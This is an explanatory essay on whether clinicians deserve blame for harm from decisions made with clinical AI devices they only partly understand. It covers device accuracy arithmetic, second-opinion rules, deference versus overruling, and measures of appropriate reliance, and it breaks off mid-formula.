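# Clinicians' responsibility for decisions made with AI they only partly understand

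## Clinical AI devices and the question of who answers for their use

Clinical AI devices are software products built on machine learning, in which a program derives statistical patterns from large numbers of past cases. Their output may be a mark on an X-ray, a risk score, a proposed diagnosis or a paragraph of advice. Clinicians, meaning doctors, nurses and other licensed professionals, consider this output when deciding how to care for individual patients. They often know how accurate the device was on average in a test, but seldom know how it arrived at a particular output or how accurate it is for patients like the one in front of them. If the patient then comes to harm, a court may have to decide who must pay, and a licensing body may have to decide whether the clinician met her professional duties. Neither decision settles the moral question of whether a clinician deserves blame for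 following a device when she could not tell that it was wrong, or for overruling it when it was right.

### What the devices do

Clinicians can use AI devices at several points in a patient's care. Some devices mark spots on a mammogram that resemble cancer, for the radiologist to confirm or dismiss. Triage software moves scans with signs of a stroke up the radiologist's list before anyone has looked at them. A hospital's record system may compute each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alert the ward when the risk is high. Other software recommends treatment. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an article on European data protection law, gives the example of a system that helps select a therapy for breast cancer. Clinicians can now also type a question into a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and get an answer in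 prose.

The fullest public record of clinical AI devices is a list kept by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices for sale. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorizations through the end of 2025, including 331 that year. The total had passed 1,600 by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). More than three quarters of the authorizations from 2023 to 2025 were in radiology. An updated product counts as a new entry if it needed a new authorization, and Lee and Youn point out that an authorized device is not necessarily in use.

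The best recent figures on use come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). It found that 72% of responding US physicians had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. O'Reilly's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026), published by the Association's news service, put the share of users at 81%, but that number includes a further 9% who were uncertain which applications their practice offered. Much of this use is not directly diagnostic. Summarizing research and standards of care was the most common use, at 39%, and 28% used AI to document visits and billing. Only 17% reported using it to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. These figures are self-reported and may miss uses that physicians don't think to mention, such as scanner software that sorts a radiologist's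 queue.

AI tools that answer in prose have spread quickly, largely without FDA review. OpenEvidence, a platform that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, estimates that 40% of US doctors use it daily, as reported by O'Reilly. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI, which composes text or images. US law does not treat all decision-support software as a medical device. One of the criteria for the exemption is that the software lets a professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. A tool's regulatory status matters less to the question of blame than what the clinician does with it, so "device" below includes software that the law does not treat as one.

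### How much the device decides

Devices also differ in how much they do without a clinician. *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* (2021), a review of 49 devices that the FDA had approved by February 2020, sorted them into three levels of autonomy. It classed 23 as assistive, meaning that the clinician has to confirm the device's finding or make the decision herself. Another 12 supplied autonomous information, such as the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, which the clinician then uses to make a decision. The other 14 supplied autonomous decisions. These include software that moves a suspected stroke to the front of the reading queue without anyone's approval.

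The proportions held fairly steady for some years after that review. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) extended the work to 104 devices approved between May 2021 and April 2023. It found that 52% were assistive (47% in the earlier set), 27% supplied autonomous information (24% earlier) and 21% supplied autonomous decisions (29% earlier).

In August 2026 the FDA proposed a finer scale for generative AI in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the scale as having four levels of activity: non-directive, directing an action, taking an action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. A second axis measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on an incorrect output. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating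 GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) illustrates the two ends of the activity scale with a health risk score and software that prescribes medication.

These levels all describe what a device is for, which may differ from its effect on a clinician. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* makes this point about European device law, where the line between informing a decision and driving it depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, "whereas the practical influence of AI systems is behavioural". A tired doctor may treat a flag as decisive even though the manufacturer labels it as one more piece of information. Most of the difficulty in assigning blame arises with assistive devices, because the clinician formally makes the decision but the device may have shaped it.

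### Accuracy, and what it leaves out

A hypothetical device flags bleeding inside the skull on CT scans of the head. A hospital runs it on 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a bleed.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device raises a flag | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Device raises no flag | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the device flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, here 810 out of 900, also 90%. A doctor who sees a flag wants to know how likely the patient is to be bleeding, which neither figure measures. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, here 90 out of 180, or 50%. Half the flags are wrong because patients without a bleed outnumber patients with one by nine to one, so wrongly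 flagging 10% of the 900 produces as many flags as correctly flagging 90% of the 100. An absent flag is much more dependable, since 810 of the 820 unflagged scans show no bleed and the device missed a bleed in only ten.

The positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is among the patients scanned (its prevalence):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

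Suppose the hospital lends the device to a clinic that scans mostly people with mild headaches, and only 20 scans in 1,000 show a bleed. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the device flags 18 scans correctly and 98 falsely, and the positive predictive value falls from 50% to about 16%. This is a simple case of a shift in patient population, where the patients a clinician uses a device on differ from those the manufacturer tested it on. A shift can also change sensitivity and specificity. If the clinic's scanner produces grainier images, or if many of the clinic's patients have had brain surgery and the training data included few such people, the device may make errors that the published figures don't reflect.

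Someone also has to choose the device's decision threshold. Devices of this kind typically compute a score for each scan and flag every scan that scores above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms. If lowering it raised sensitivity to 95% and cut specificity to 80%, the device would flag 275 of the hospital's 1,000 scans. Of those flags, 95 would be correct, and the device would miss five bleeds instead of ten. The better setting depends on how much worse a missed bleed is than a false alarm. Working out what a clinician gains or loses by following the flags requires a separate calculation.

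Even a doctor who knows all these numbers knows only averages. Suppose 70 of the 100 bleeds are large and 30 are thin films of blood against the skull, and the device finds 69 of the large ones and 21 of the thin ones. Its overall sensitivity is 90%, but its sensitivity for thin bleeds is only 70%. A doctor who knows only the overall figure will trust the absence of a flag too much in patients whose bleeds are hardest to see.

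A radiologist usually cannot follow an AI device's reasoning on the scan in front of her. A device is opaque to a person who cannot trace how its inputs led to its output. Some opacity comes from the method, since a modern image-reading program combines a vast number of learned values, few of which correspond to anything a radiologist would recognize. Manufacturers add to it when they do not disclose how they built the device or whose scans they trained it on. The result is partial understanding, in which a clinician knows some facts about a device, such as its average accuracy, but not how it reached a particular output or how accurate it is for a particular patient.

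### The argument about blame

An emergency physician works a night shift with the head-CT device. One patient has one of the ten bleeds that it misses. She notices a faint bright line along the inside of the skull, but because the device hasn't flagged the scan, she takes the line for a flaw in the image. The patient goes home and returns a day later with a much larger bleed. A false flag can also do harm. It may lead her to stop a blood thinner that another patient needs, and he has a stroke. In both cases she relied on the device, in the sense that she let its output change what she did, and the output was wrong.

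There is an argument that clinicians in her position are often not to blame. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A clinician is to blame for harm from a decision made with a device only if she could have relied on the device better and knew, or should have known, how.
2. To rely on it better, she must be able to tell, case by case, which outputs to accept.
3. Clinicians who only partly understand a device cannot do this reliably.
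4. Clinicians only partly understand most of the devices they use.
5. So clinicians are often not to blame for such harm, although law and professional rules hold them answerable for it.

Premise 1 rests on two conditions that philosophers commonly place on blame. The control condition requires that the person could have acted otherwise and so affected the outcome. The epistemic condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and risking. Both are necessary, so the physician is not to blame if either is unmet. If the hospital had circulated a warning that the device misses thin bleeds and she had left it unread, her ignorance would not excuse her, because she should have known. The premise concerns only the way she used the device, so she may still deserve blame if she never looked at the scan.

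According to premise 2, relying better means judging each output on its merits. The physician would have to distrust the missing flag on this scan but still trust it on the 810 scans where it is correct. This omits fixed rules for whole classes of cases, such as sending every unflagged scan of a patient over 70 to a second reader, which a physician can follow without judging any single output.

Experimenters can test whether clinicians can make such judgments by showing them a mixture of right and wrong outputs and counting how many of each they accept. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on the quality of health care, describes the situation that premise 3 refers to. Clinicians increasingly review what a device produces instead of producing it themselves, and they act as the "final filter" on its errors, often with limited insight into how or why it reached its conclusion. The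 agency adds that this arrangement depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

Premise 4 concerns the devices and the information that comes with them, and both opacity and thin evidence support it. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports on a study of 1,357 devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 of them to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward from the start of the study. They found only three that had been evaluated for outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. A conscientious clinician who looked for such trials would therefore find little evidence for most devices.

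If clinicians only partly understand most AI devices, and partial understanding does not let them tell right outputs from wrong ones, then in many cases of harm they could not have judged better when to rely on the device, and they are not to blame. This does not cover every case, because some devices are simple enough to understand well and some errors are so obvious that any competent clinician would notice them.

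Liability, a legal obligation to compensate for harm, can exist without moral blame, and a licensing body can discipline a clinician whether or not anyone was hurt. Holding a blameless clinician answerable is therefore not contradictory, though it may be unjust. Lawton, Morgan, Porter and colleagues warn in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* that the standard model of AI-supported decisions may reduce the clinician to a "sense check" on the device and still leave her legally accountable. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, describes "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their readiness to adopt it, they ranked clear liability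 frameworks first, ahead of closer monitoring of devices on the market and more oversight by the FDA.

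## What it means for a clinician and a device to decide together

Premise 2 of the argument about blame assumes that a clinician can improve how she relies on a device only by judging its outputs one at a time. Whether that is true depends partly on the device's role in the decision. A hospital can use the same head-CT device on a night shift in several ways, and each gives the emergency physician a different task.

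### Five ways of sharing the work

The physician can use the device as an instrument, as she would a thermometer. She finds a bleed, the device measures its volume, and she decides what the volume means for the patient. She can take advice from it, letting a flag draw her attention to part of the scan before she has made up her mind. She can get a second opinion, a complete diagnosis based on the same evidence, which normally comes from a colleague but which some devices can now produce. The hospital can delegate a task, for instance by letting software reorder the reading queue. Or the physician can read the scan alone and write down her conclusion before she looks at the device's output and compares the two.

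| Arrangement | Who forms the judgement | Who can give reasons for it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | The clinician, using a measurement | The clinician |
| Advice | The clinician, after considering a suggestion | The clinician; a human adviser can also explain the suggestion |
| Second opinion | The clinician and a colleague or device, separately; the clinician then settles the diagnosis | The clinician, and the colleague if there is one |
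| Delegation | Whoever or whatever receives the task | A human delegate; for a device, the hospital can explain why it chose the device but not why it gave this output |
| Independent reading, then comparison | The clinician, once before and once after seeing the output | The clinician, for her first conclusion and for any change to it |

When a device replaces a person in giving a second opinion or carrying out a delegated task, nobody is available to defend the judgement. This matters much less for a measurement. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) adopts the bioethicist Edmund Pellegrino's view that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. It concludes that a clinician cannot transfer her accountability to a tool that does none of these things. A reader who doubts that responsibility requires consciousness can still accept this conclusion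 on practical grounds, because a licensing body can question and discipline a doctor but not a program.

The way clinicians use a device can also drift from the hospital's protocol. If a physician glances at the device's output before she looks at the scan, that output becomes advice rather than an independent reading, even if the protocol still calls it independent.

### Second opinions and the rule of disagreement

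Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, classify second opinions by what prompts them. A patient who doubts a diagnosis may ask for one, or a physician unsure of her own reading may ask a colleague, often informally. In other cases, the type of illness triggers the second opinion. Germany's breast cancer screening programme automatically has a second expert check the first one's diagnosis, because experts often differ and both missed cancers and false alarms do serious harm. This category also includes conferences at which several specialties settle a cancer diagnosis together.

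A physician who gives a second opinion has to take the same care as if the case were her own, which separates a second opinion from advice. A colleague who remarks in the corridor that thin bleeds are easy to miss is giving advice, but if she opens the scan and reports a bleed, she is giving a second opinion. By this standard, software must be able to reach a diagnosis to give a second opinion, and supplying a measurement or solving part of the problem is not enough.

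Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement" for devices that can contradict a physician's diagnosis. The physician may go ahead if the device's diagnosis matches her initial one, but she must get a second opinion from another physician if it contradicts hers.

In *Agree to disagree*, a commentary on the proposal, Jongsma and Sand (2022) find three premises behind it. The first is that a physician must justify her final diagnosis if another opinion contradicts her initial one, but not if it agrees. The second is that two physicians can provide this justification together by telling each other what they saw and why they weighed it as they did. The third is that a physician cannot do this with a device because she cannot find out why its opinion differs from hers.

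Kempt and Nagel do not expect explanation software to change this. Tools such as LIME estimate which features of an input most affected an output. The physician then has to interpret those features using her own assumptions, so she gets more evidence to interpret rather than a colleague's reasons. A colleague can also change her mind on learning that the patient once had brain surgery. The physician could alter the device's settings until it produced a result she found sensible, but then it would no longer be a check on her judgment. She is left with an opinion that she may not dismiss without justification and cannot argue with, so the rule brings in someone she can argue with.

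Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees with her and dies in an accident before they can talk. They hold that the physician may not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. The analogy does not fully support the rule, because the opinion keeps its value as evidence after the colleague's death. If the colleague left a note that read "bleed, left side", the physician would be foolish to ignore it and ought to look at the left side again. But she has no one who can help her work out which of them made the mistake.

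The rule matters to the argument about blame because the physician can follow it without knowing whether the device is right. In the earlier example, the emergency physician dismissed a faint line on the scan because the device had not flagged it. If she had first recorded "possible bleed", the missing flag would have counted as a disagreement and a second physician would have looked at the scan. So, contrary to premise 2, she could have relied on the device better without any special skill at spotting its errors.

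An automated second opinion works only if the physician makes her own diagnosis first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that she might look at the device's diagnosis first and construct her own to match. They suggest software that responds only after she has made her diagnosis, together with an appeal to her professional ethics.

### When physician and device agree

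Suppose, for illustration, that the physician reads the hospital's 1,000 scans as accurately as the head-CT device, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that her errors are independent of the device's. The two will agree on 820 scans and disagree on 180, which a second physician reads under the rule. On ten of the 820, the physician and the device are both wrong, so the rule misses nine false alarms and one missed bleed.

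But thin bleeds are hard for people to see too. If the physician misses six of the ten bleeds that the device misses, six patients go home under the rule with no further check, and she is more confident about each of them than she would have been without the device. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, call this "false confirmation", a term they take from Rosenbacke and colleagues.

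Jongsma and Sand object that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. Two readers can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, so a physician who doesn't know the other reader's reasons cannot tell whether the agreement confirms her diagnosis. They add that the decision to seek a second opinion already has to be justified, whatever that opinion is. They argue that if agreement and disagreement need the same justification, they also need the same remedy, and a second physician would have to read all 1,000 scans. The device would then make diagnosis slower, which may be reason enough to reject the rule.

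The objection shows that agreement between physician and device needs justifying, but it gives weaker support to the further claim that agreement requires another physician. In the example with unrelated errors, 810 of the 820 agreed readings are correct, or about 99%, and a hospital that had measured this could reasonably let its physicians proceed on agreement. The justification would then come from the record of physicians and device working together, even though they exchange no reasons in any single case. Producing that record requires a study of that particular combination, and the device's published accuracy is not enough. Jongsma and Sand themselves accept that opacity is less worrying in simple visual tasks such as classifying a skin lesion, where the features the device uses have a well-understood relation to the disease.

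One can also doubt that second opinions are exchanges of reasons. Kempt and Nagel discuss such an argument from Braun and colleagues, who stress how uncertain most diagnoses are. For Braun and colleagues, a contrary opinion is one more thing for the physician to weigh, and her task is the same whether it comes from a person or a device. Kempt and Nagel reply that doctors do treat a colleague's second opinion as the verdict of an equal. Practice probably supports both sides. Specialists at a cancer conference argue with one another, whereas a physician who sends a scan away for review may get back two lines of text and never speak to the person who wrote them. Those two lines are still useful to her, so a device's output is not worthless just because the device cannot discuss it. In a hard case, though, the physician can phone the colleague and discuss it.

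Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule removes much of the appeal of such devices. A hospital that follows it needs one physician to make every initial diagnosis and another on call for cases where the device disagrees, so the device does little to relieve a shortage of experts. They limit the rule to places where doctors are available. Where there are none, they think the need for some diagnosis outweighs the concern about who is responsible for it.

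### Whether a device can be a peer

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. According to the equal-weight view, someone who learns that a peer disagrees with her should give the peer's opinion as much weight as her own and become less confident. Kempt and Nagel rely on this view. They argue that a physician must answer a colleague's contrary opinion because licensed physicians are peers about a diagnosis.

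A device doesn't fit the definition of a peer well. It has different evidence from the physician, since the head-CT device processes a scan, while she has also watched the patient walk in and heard how the headache began. The two may also be equally accurate on average but have opposite strengths, for example if one is better on large bleeds and the other on thin ones. Kempt and Nagel add that a peer has to be able to give reasons and respond to them. Pozzi and colleagues observe that philosophers already find it hard to establish that two humans are peers, and that some of the usual criteria, such as intelligence and freedom from bias, hardly apply to software.

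Clinicians differ on what kind of colleague an AI device resembles. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025) reports interviews about AI tools for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. Some highly experienced clinicians consulted the device in the few cases where they were still unsure after their own examination. They compared this to asking a colleague, but some meant a more expert colleague, others an equal and others a "less expert colleague". One general practitioner likened the device to "another person in the room".

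Whether a device counts as a clinician's peer matters less than the debate suggests. A doctor who has felt a cool forehead changes her mind when a thermometer reads 40 degrees, even though she doesn't consider the thermometer a peer. To decide how much weight to give a device that contradicts her, she needs to know how often it is right in similar cases and whether it tends to make the same mistakes she does. She can then use probability to work out how far to shift her confidence.

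### Deferring and overruling

If accuracy is what counts, a physician who disagrees with a more accurate device should apparently defer to it. Pozzi and colleagues trace this position to two papers. In 2020, Grote and Berens considered a dermatologist and a device that classify the same skin lesion differently and with similar confidence. They wrote that deferring to the device would seem reasonable because its developers have probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts. In 2021, Bjerring and Busch argued that a practitioner who faces a superior device has an epistemic obligation to align her verdict with the device's. Her practical know-how may excuse her for departing from the output, but she must then explain why she did.

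Neither paper is simply an instruction to obey the algorithm. Grote and Berens stress how hard it is to weigh the output without knowing how the algorithm produced it. Bjerring and Busch add that a practitioner who meets her epistemic obligation will violate central tenets of patient-centred medicine, which leaves her with a dilemma.

Pozzi and colleagues think it is too quick to conclude from a device's average performance that a physician should defer to it about a single patient. They argue that researchers often overstate the results in which devices beat doctors, and that such comparisons leave out what an experienced clinician notices but cannot quantify. A physician who defers also cannot explain to the patient why this treatment was chosen. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026), an article on English law, argues that statistical superiority alone cannot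 oblige doctors even to adopt a device. These points count against automatic deference, but they do not show that a physician does better by keeping to her own judgment. If the device is right in most of the cases where the two disagree, and she cannot pick out the exceptions, her patients will be worse off on average when she overrules it.

Official guidance, by contrast, tends to give the clinician the final say. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health asks that clinicians be able to override AI systems, and the American Medical Association's 2024 principles call, with few exceptions, for a human who can do so. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output. Pozzi and colleagues complain that texts like these don't explain when a clinician should override the system. One guideline tells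 clinicians to overrule predictions "when necessary" but leaves them to work out when that is.

The complaint is fair, though it partly concerns a question these texts do not address. A right to override determines who has the final say, but a clinician who holds it may still accept nearly every output. Pozzi and colleagues concede that the overruling position does not require her to reject the device's output whenever she disagrees with it. Their example of harm from overruling is a 2015 accident at the Alton Towers theme park, where five people were seriously injured on the Smiler rollercoaster after a person overrode a computerized safety system. That system had no connection with medical AI, and they acknowledge that hardly anyone has studied patients harmed because a clinician rejected a correct output.

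Clinicians who have the formal authority to overrule a device can still have strong reasons not to. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and she faces liability for the delay if the flag was right.

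### A clot in the lung

Pozzi and colleagues test all three positions (deferring, overruling, and asking a second physician) on a hypothetical case they wrote with clinicians' help. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. A CT scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in an artery of the lung. The clot is small and in a minor branch.

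Acute pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, kills up to 30% of patients if untreated. The usual treatment is an anticoagulant, or blood thinner, which stops the clot from growing and new ones from forming but can cause serious bleeding. Small clots in minor branches may not always need treatment, especially in patients who bleed easily. The evidence is mixed, and the guidelines leave room for discretion.

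The hospital uses an imaginary device called PE-TER, which recommends treatments for pulmonary embolism. It has been in routine use for over five years and performs about as well as human clinicians. For one patient, it recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and is worried about taking anticoagulants because of past bad experiences.

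Deferring would mean setting aside what Dr. Parker has learned at the bedside. Pozzi and colleagues suppose that PE-TER compared the patient with others who were stable and generally healthy, for whom the full dose had worked best. That detail helps her more than they point out, because someone with kidney disease and a history of bleeding is not generally healthy. If the device did make this comparison, it used the wrong patients, and she has an ordinary factual reason to reject the output. But because the device is opaque, she may never discover that it made the comparison.

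In their view, overruling the device wastes whatever it has to offer. Its output might prompt Dr. Parker to reconsider and prescribe a short course of anticoagulant, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full treatment. That option is lost if Dr. Parker can only follow or reject the device.

They give two reasons against seeking a second human opinion. Embolism has to be treated promptly, and a second physician might propose a different treatment, such as a clot-dissolving drug, leaving three opinions instead of two. Neither reason is decisive here. The patient is stable and Dr. Parker's own plan is to wait and watch, so there is probably time for a telephone call. A third opinion can complicate the decision, but the second physician can also notice something that both Dr. Parker and the device have missed.

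Pozzi and colleagues recommend treating a disagreement between clinician and device as a signal that the case is uncertain, not as a contest that one side has to win. They use the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition of epistemic authority, by which an authority's word gives people a reason to disregard their other evidence. They would give neither the device nor the clinician that status. The device's output is evidence to be read together with everything else. When Dr. Parker and PE-TER disagree, she should first ask why. They may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or differ over what is worth pursuing. She can then reconsider her view, repeat a test, look for more information, adjust a dose or refer the patient to another specialist.

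This describes good clinical thinking better than any of the three positions does, but it does not tell Dr. Parker which response to choose, the same fault the paper finds in the guidelines on overruling. The paper rejects any standard protocol for all disagreements and leaves the criteria to future research. Its preferred compromise also needs its own evidence. A short course exposes the patient to some risk of bleeding and may protect too little against another clot, and a treatment halfway between two proposals may not be better than both. The rule of disagreement is cruder, but a hospital can check afterwards whether a physician followed it much more easily than whether she reflected on a disagreement as carefully as she should have.

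### Facts, and what matters to the patient

Some disagreements between a clinician and a device are about facts. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma present a 68-year-old patient whose symptoms could come from a severe heart condition or from a less urgent stomach or gut problem. If the clinician and the device disagree about the cause, at least one of them is wrong, and further tests may show which.

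Dr. Parker and PE-TER could agree on every fact and still recommend different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full dose of anticoagulant would prevent three dangerous clots in every 100 patients like this one and cause four major bleeds. If a clot and a bleed are equally bad, monitoring is better, because it avoids four bleeds and allows only three clots. If a clot is twice as bad as a bleed, the three clots count as six, and treatment is better. Treatment becomes the better choice once a clot is more than one and a third times as bad as a bleed, and no scan can determine whether that is true for this patient. Pozzi and colleagues similarly observe that both recommendations are cautious, but that one guards against clots and the other against bleeding.

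Disagreements about how to weigh evidence can also be about facts or values. Asking how much the patient's earlier bleed should count may mean asking how likely it makes another one, which a study could answer. It may also mean asking how bad another bleed would be for someone who has already been through one, which the patient is better placed to judge than the doctor or the device.

A one-line recommendation hides this difference. "Full dose" may reflect a high estimate of the chance of a clot, or a weighting of clots against bleeds that somebody built into the software or that it learned from past prescriptions. The ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors raise the same concern about devices that read scans, according to an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI. Patients differ in how they weigh an unnecessary procedure against a missed illness,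 and the device's calculation does not always include their preferences. The threshold for flagging a scan already contains such a weighting, so even a bare flag on a head CT is partly a value judgment.

A second physician can therefore help much more with a disagreement about the risks than with one about how much each risk matters to the patient. She may notice that Dr. Parker has underestimated the chance of a clot, but she has no special knowledge of how much this patient fears another bleed. To learn that, Dr. Parker has to explain both risks to the patient and ask. Pozzi and colleagues hold that a disagreement over treatment gives Dr. Parker a duty of this kind, because she must at least tell the patient about the embolism that she and the device both recognise.

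The difference also affects what counts as relying on a device badly. PE-TER's recommendation could rest on accurate probabilities and still be wrong for a patient who would rather risk a clot than a bleed. If Dr. Parker explains the choice properly, follows the patient's wishes and monitors closely, a growing clot does not show that she should have accepted the recommendation. But if she misjudged the chance of a clot and presented her estimate to the patient as fact, the patient's consent does not excuse her. Whether she is at fault depends on whether she could have known better.

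## Appropriate reliance: definition and arithmetic

A clinician who follows a device's advice and harms a patient may still have relied on the device well and been unlucky. Testing premise 2 therefore requires a standard of good reliance that does not depend on the outcome of a single case.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and either can exist without the other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. It points out that people may trust a system merely because it agrees with them, and may have to rely on a system they distrust. For example, a radiologist who distrusts her hospital's triage software still reads the scans in the order it sets.

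A device is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. If the head-CT device displayed a percentage instead of a flag and was calibrated, about 30 of every 100 scans marked "30%" would show a bleed. A calibrated device can still be useless. At a hospital where 10% of scans show a bleed, a device that displayed "10%" for every patient would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help doctors tell which patients have one.

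A clinician's trust is calibrated if her confidence in the device matches how often it is right. A physician who has learned that a device's "30%" usually means 10% has calibrated trust in a badly calibrated device. Calibrated trust doesn't guarantee good decisions about individual patients, because a physician can know that half of all flags are right without knowing which ones.

Questionnaires about trust are a poor guide to appropriate reliance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 members of the British public 15 AI predictions each about skin lesions. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and estimated its accuracy, but neither rating measures whether they would have acted on the prediction. The two ratings were so closely correlated (0.87) that participants may not have distinguished between them, and there was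 no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

### Why a good outcome does not prove good reliance

Many researchers call reliance appropriate when a person accepts a correct output or rejects an incorrect one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and raises two objections. Nobody can apply the standard until the correct answer is known, and it can grade identical conduct differently. Suppose two patients have the same kind of headache and scans that look alike. The device flags neither scan, the physician sees nothing on either, and she sends both patients home. One of them has a bleed too thin to show. By the outcome-graded standard, she over-relied on the device for that patient and relied on it appropriately for the other, although she had the same evidence and did the same thing in both cases.

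A good outcome is equally weak proof of appropriate reliance. A physician who accepted every output of the head-CT device without opening a scan would still be right about 900 of the hospital's 1,000 patients.

Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance. By this standard, a person relies on an AI system appropriately if she accepts its answer when she can expect it to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the system, she has acted appropriately even when it errs.

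Fok and Weld note that a person may misjudge how accurate she is compared with the AI. A physician who overrates herself will reject outputs that she sincerely expects to be worse than her own reading. When this standard is used to assign blame, it should therefore use the expectation supported by the evidence available to her, including a safety warning that she received but did not read. Appropriate reliance then means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, as far as that evidence allows.

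### Measuring reliance

A single outcome reveals little about a physician's strategy compared with a long run of cases. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered a question alone, saw the AI's answer and then answered again. Nearly all were lay people, so these are mainly studies of how the public uses advice. If a participant's first answer matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or kept her own view, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) observe in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, so the informative cases are those in which the first answer differs from the AI's.

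When a doctor and a device disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose Dr. Ames and Dr. Bell each disagree with a device about 100 scans, and the device is right about 70 of them. Each doctor switches to the device's answer on 56 of those 70. Dr. Ames also switches on 18 of the 30 scans that the device gets wrong, and Dr. Bell switches on 12. The table gives the main measures for both doctors and for a doctor who always defers to the device. Most of the formulas appear in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), and the ratio comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024).

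| Measure, for disagreements only | Dr. Ames | Dr. Bell | Always defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction: how often she adopts the device's answer | 74% | 68% | 100% |
| Relative AI reliance: share of the device's right answers she adopts | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance: share of the device's wrong answers she rejects | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Appropriate reliance ratio: rate of adopting right answers divided by rate of adopting wrong ones | 1.33 | 2 | 1 |
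| Accuracy of her final answers | 68% | 74% | 70% |

How often someone follows an AI is a poor measure of how well she uses it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and a person who follows it two thirds of the time. Her accuracy is 100% if she overrides the AI exactly when it is wrong, and one third if she overrides it only when it is right.

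Published figures for over-reliance also depend on what the researchers counted. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, any wrong final answer that matches the AI's is over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to rank three AI models' answers to 315 clinical cases. They counted a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance, and the physicians ranked 23.9% of the main model's wrong answers first. But a strict ranking puts some answer first even when all three are wrong, and the study did not record the physicians changing their own diagnoses, so the figure is better evidence of which answers they preferred than of what they would have done for a patient.

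### When judging each case beats deferring

The doctors' accuracy in the table follows from three quantities. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the device is right. Let s1 be the probability that the clinician switches to the device's answer when it is right, and s0 the probability that she switches when it is wrong. She ends up right if she adopts a right answer or keeps her own right answer, so her accuracy over the disagreements is:

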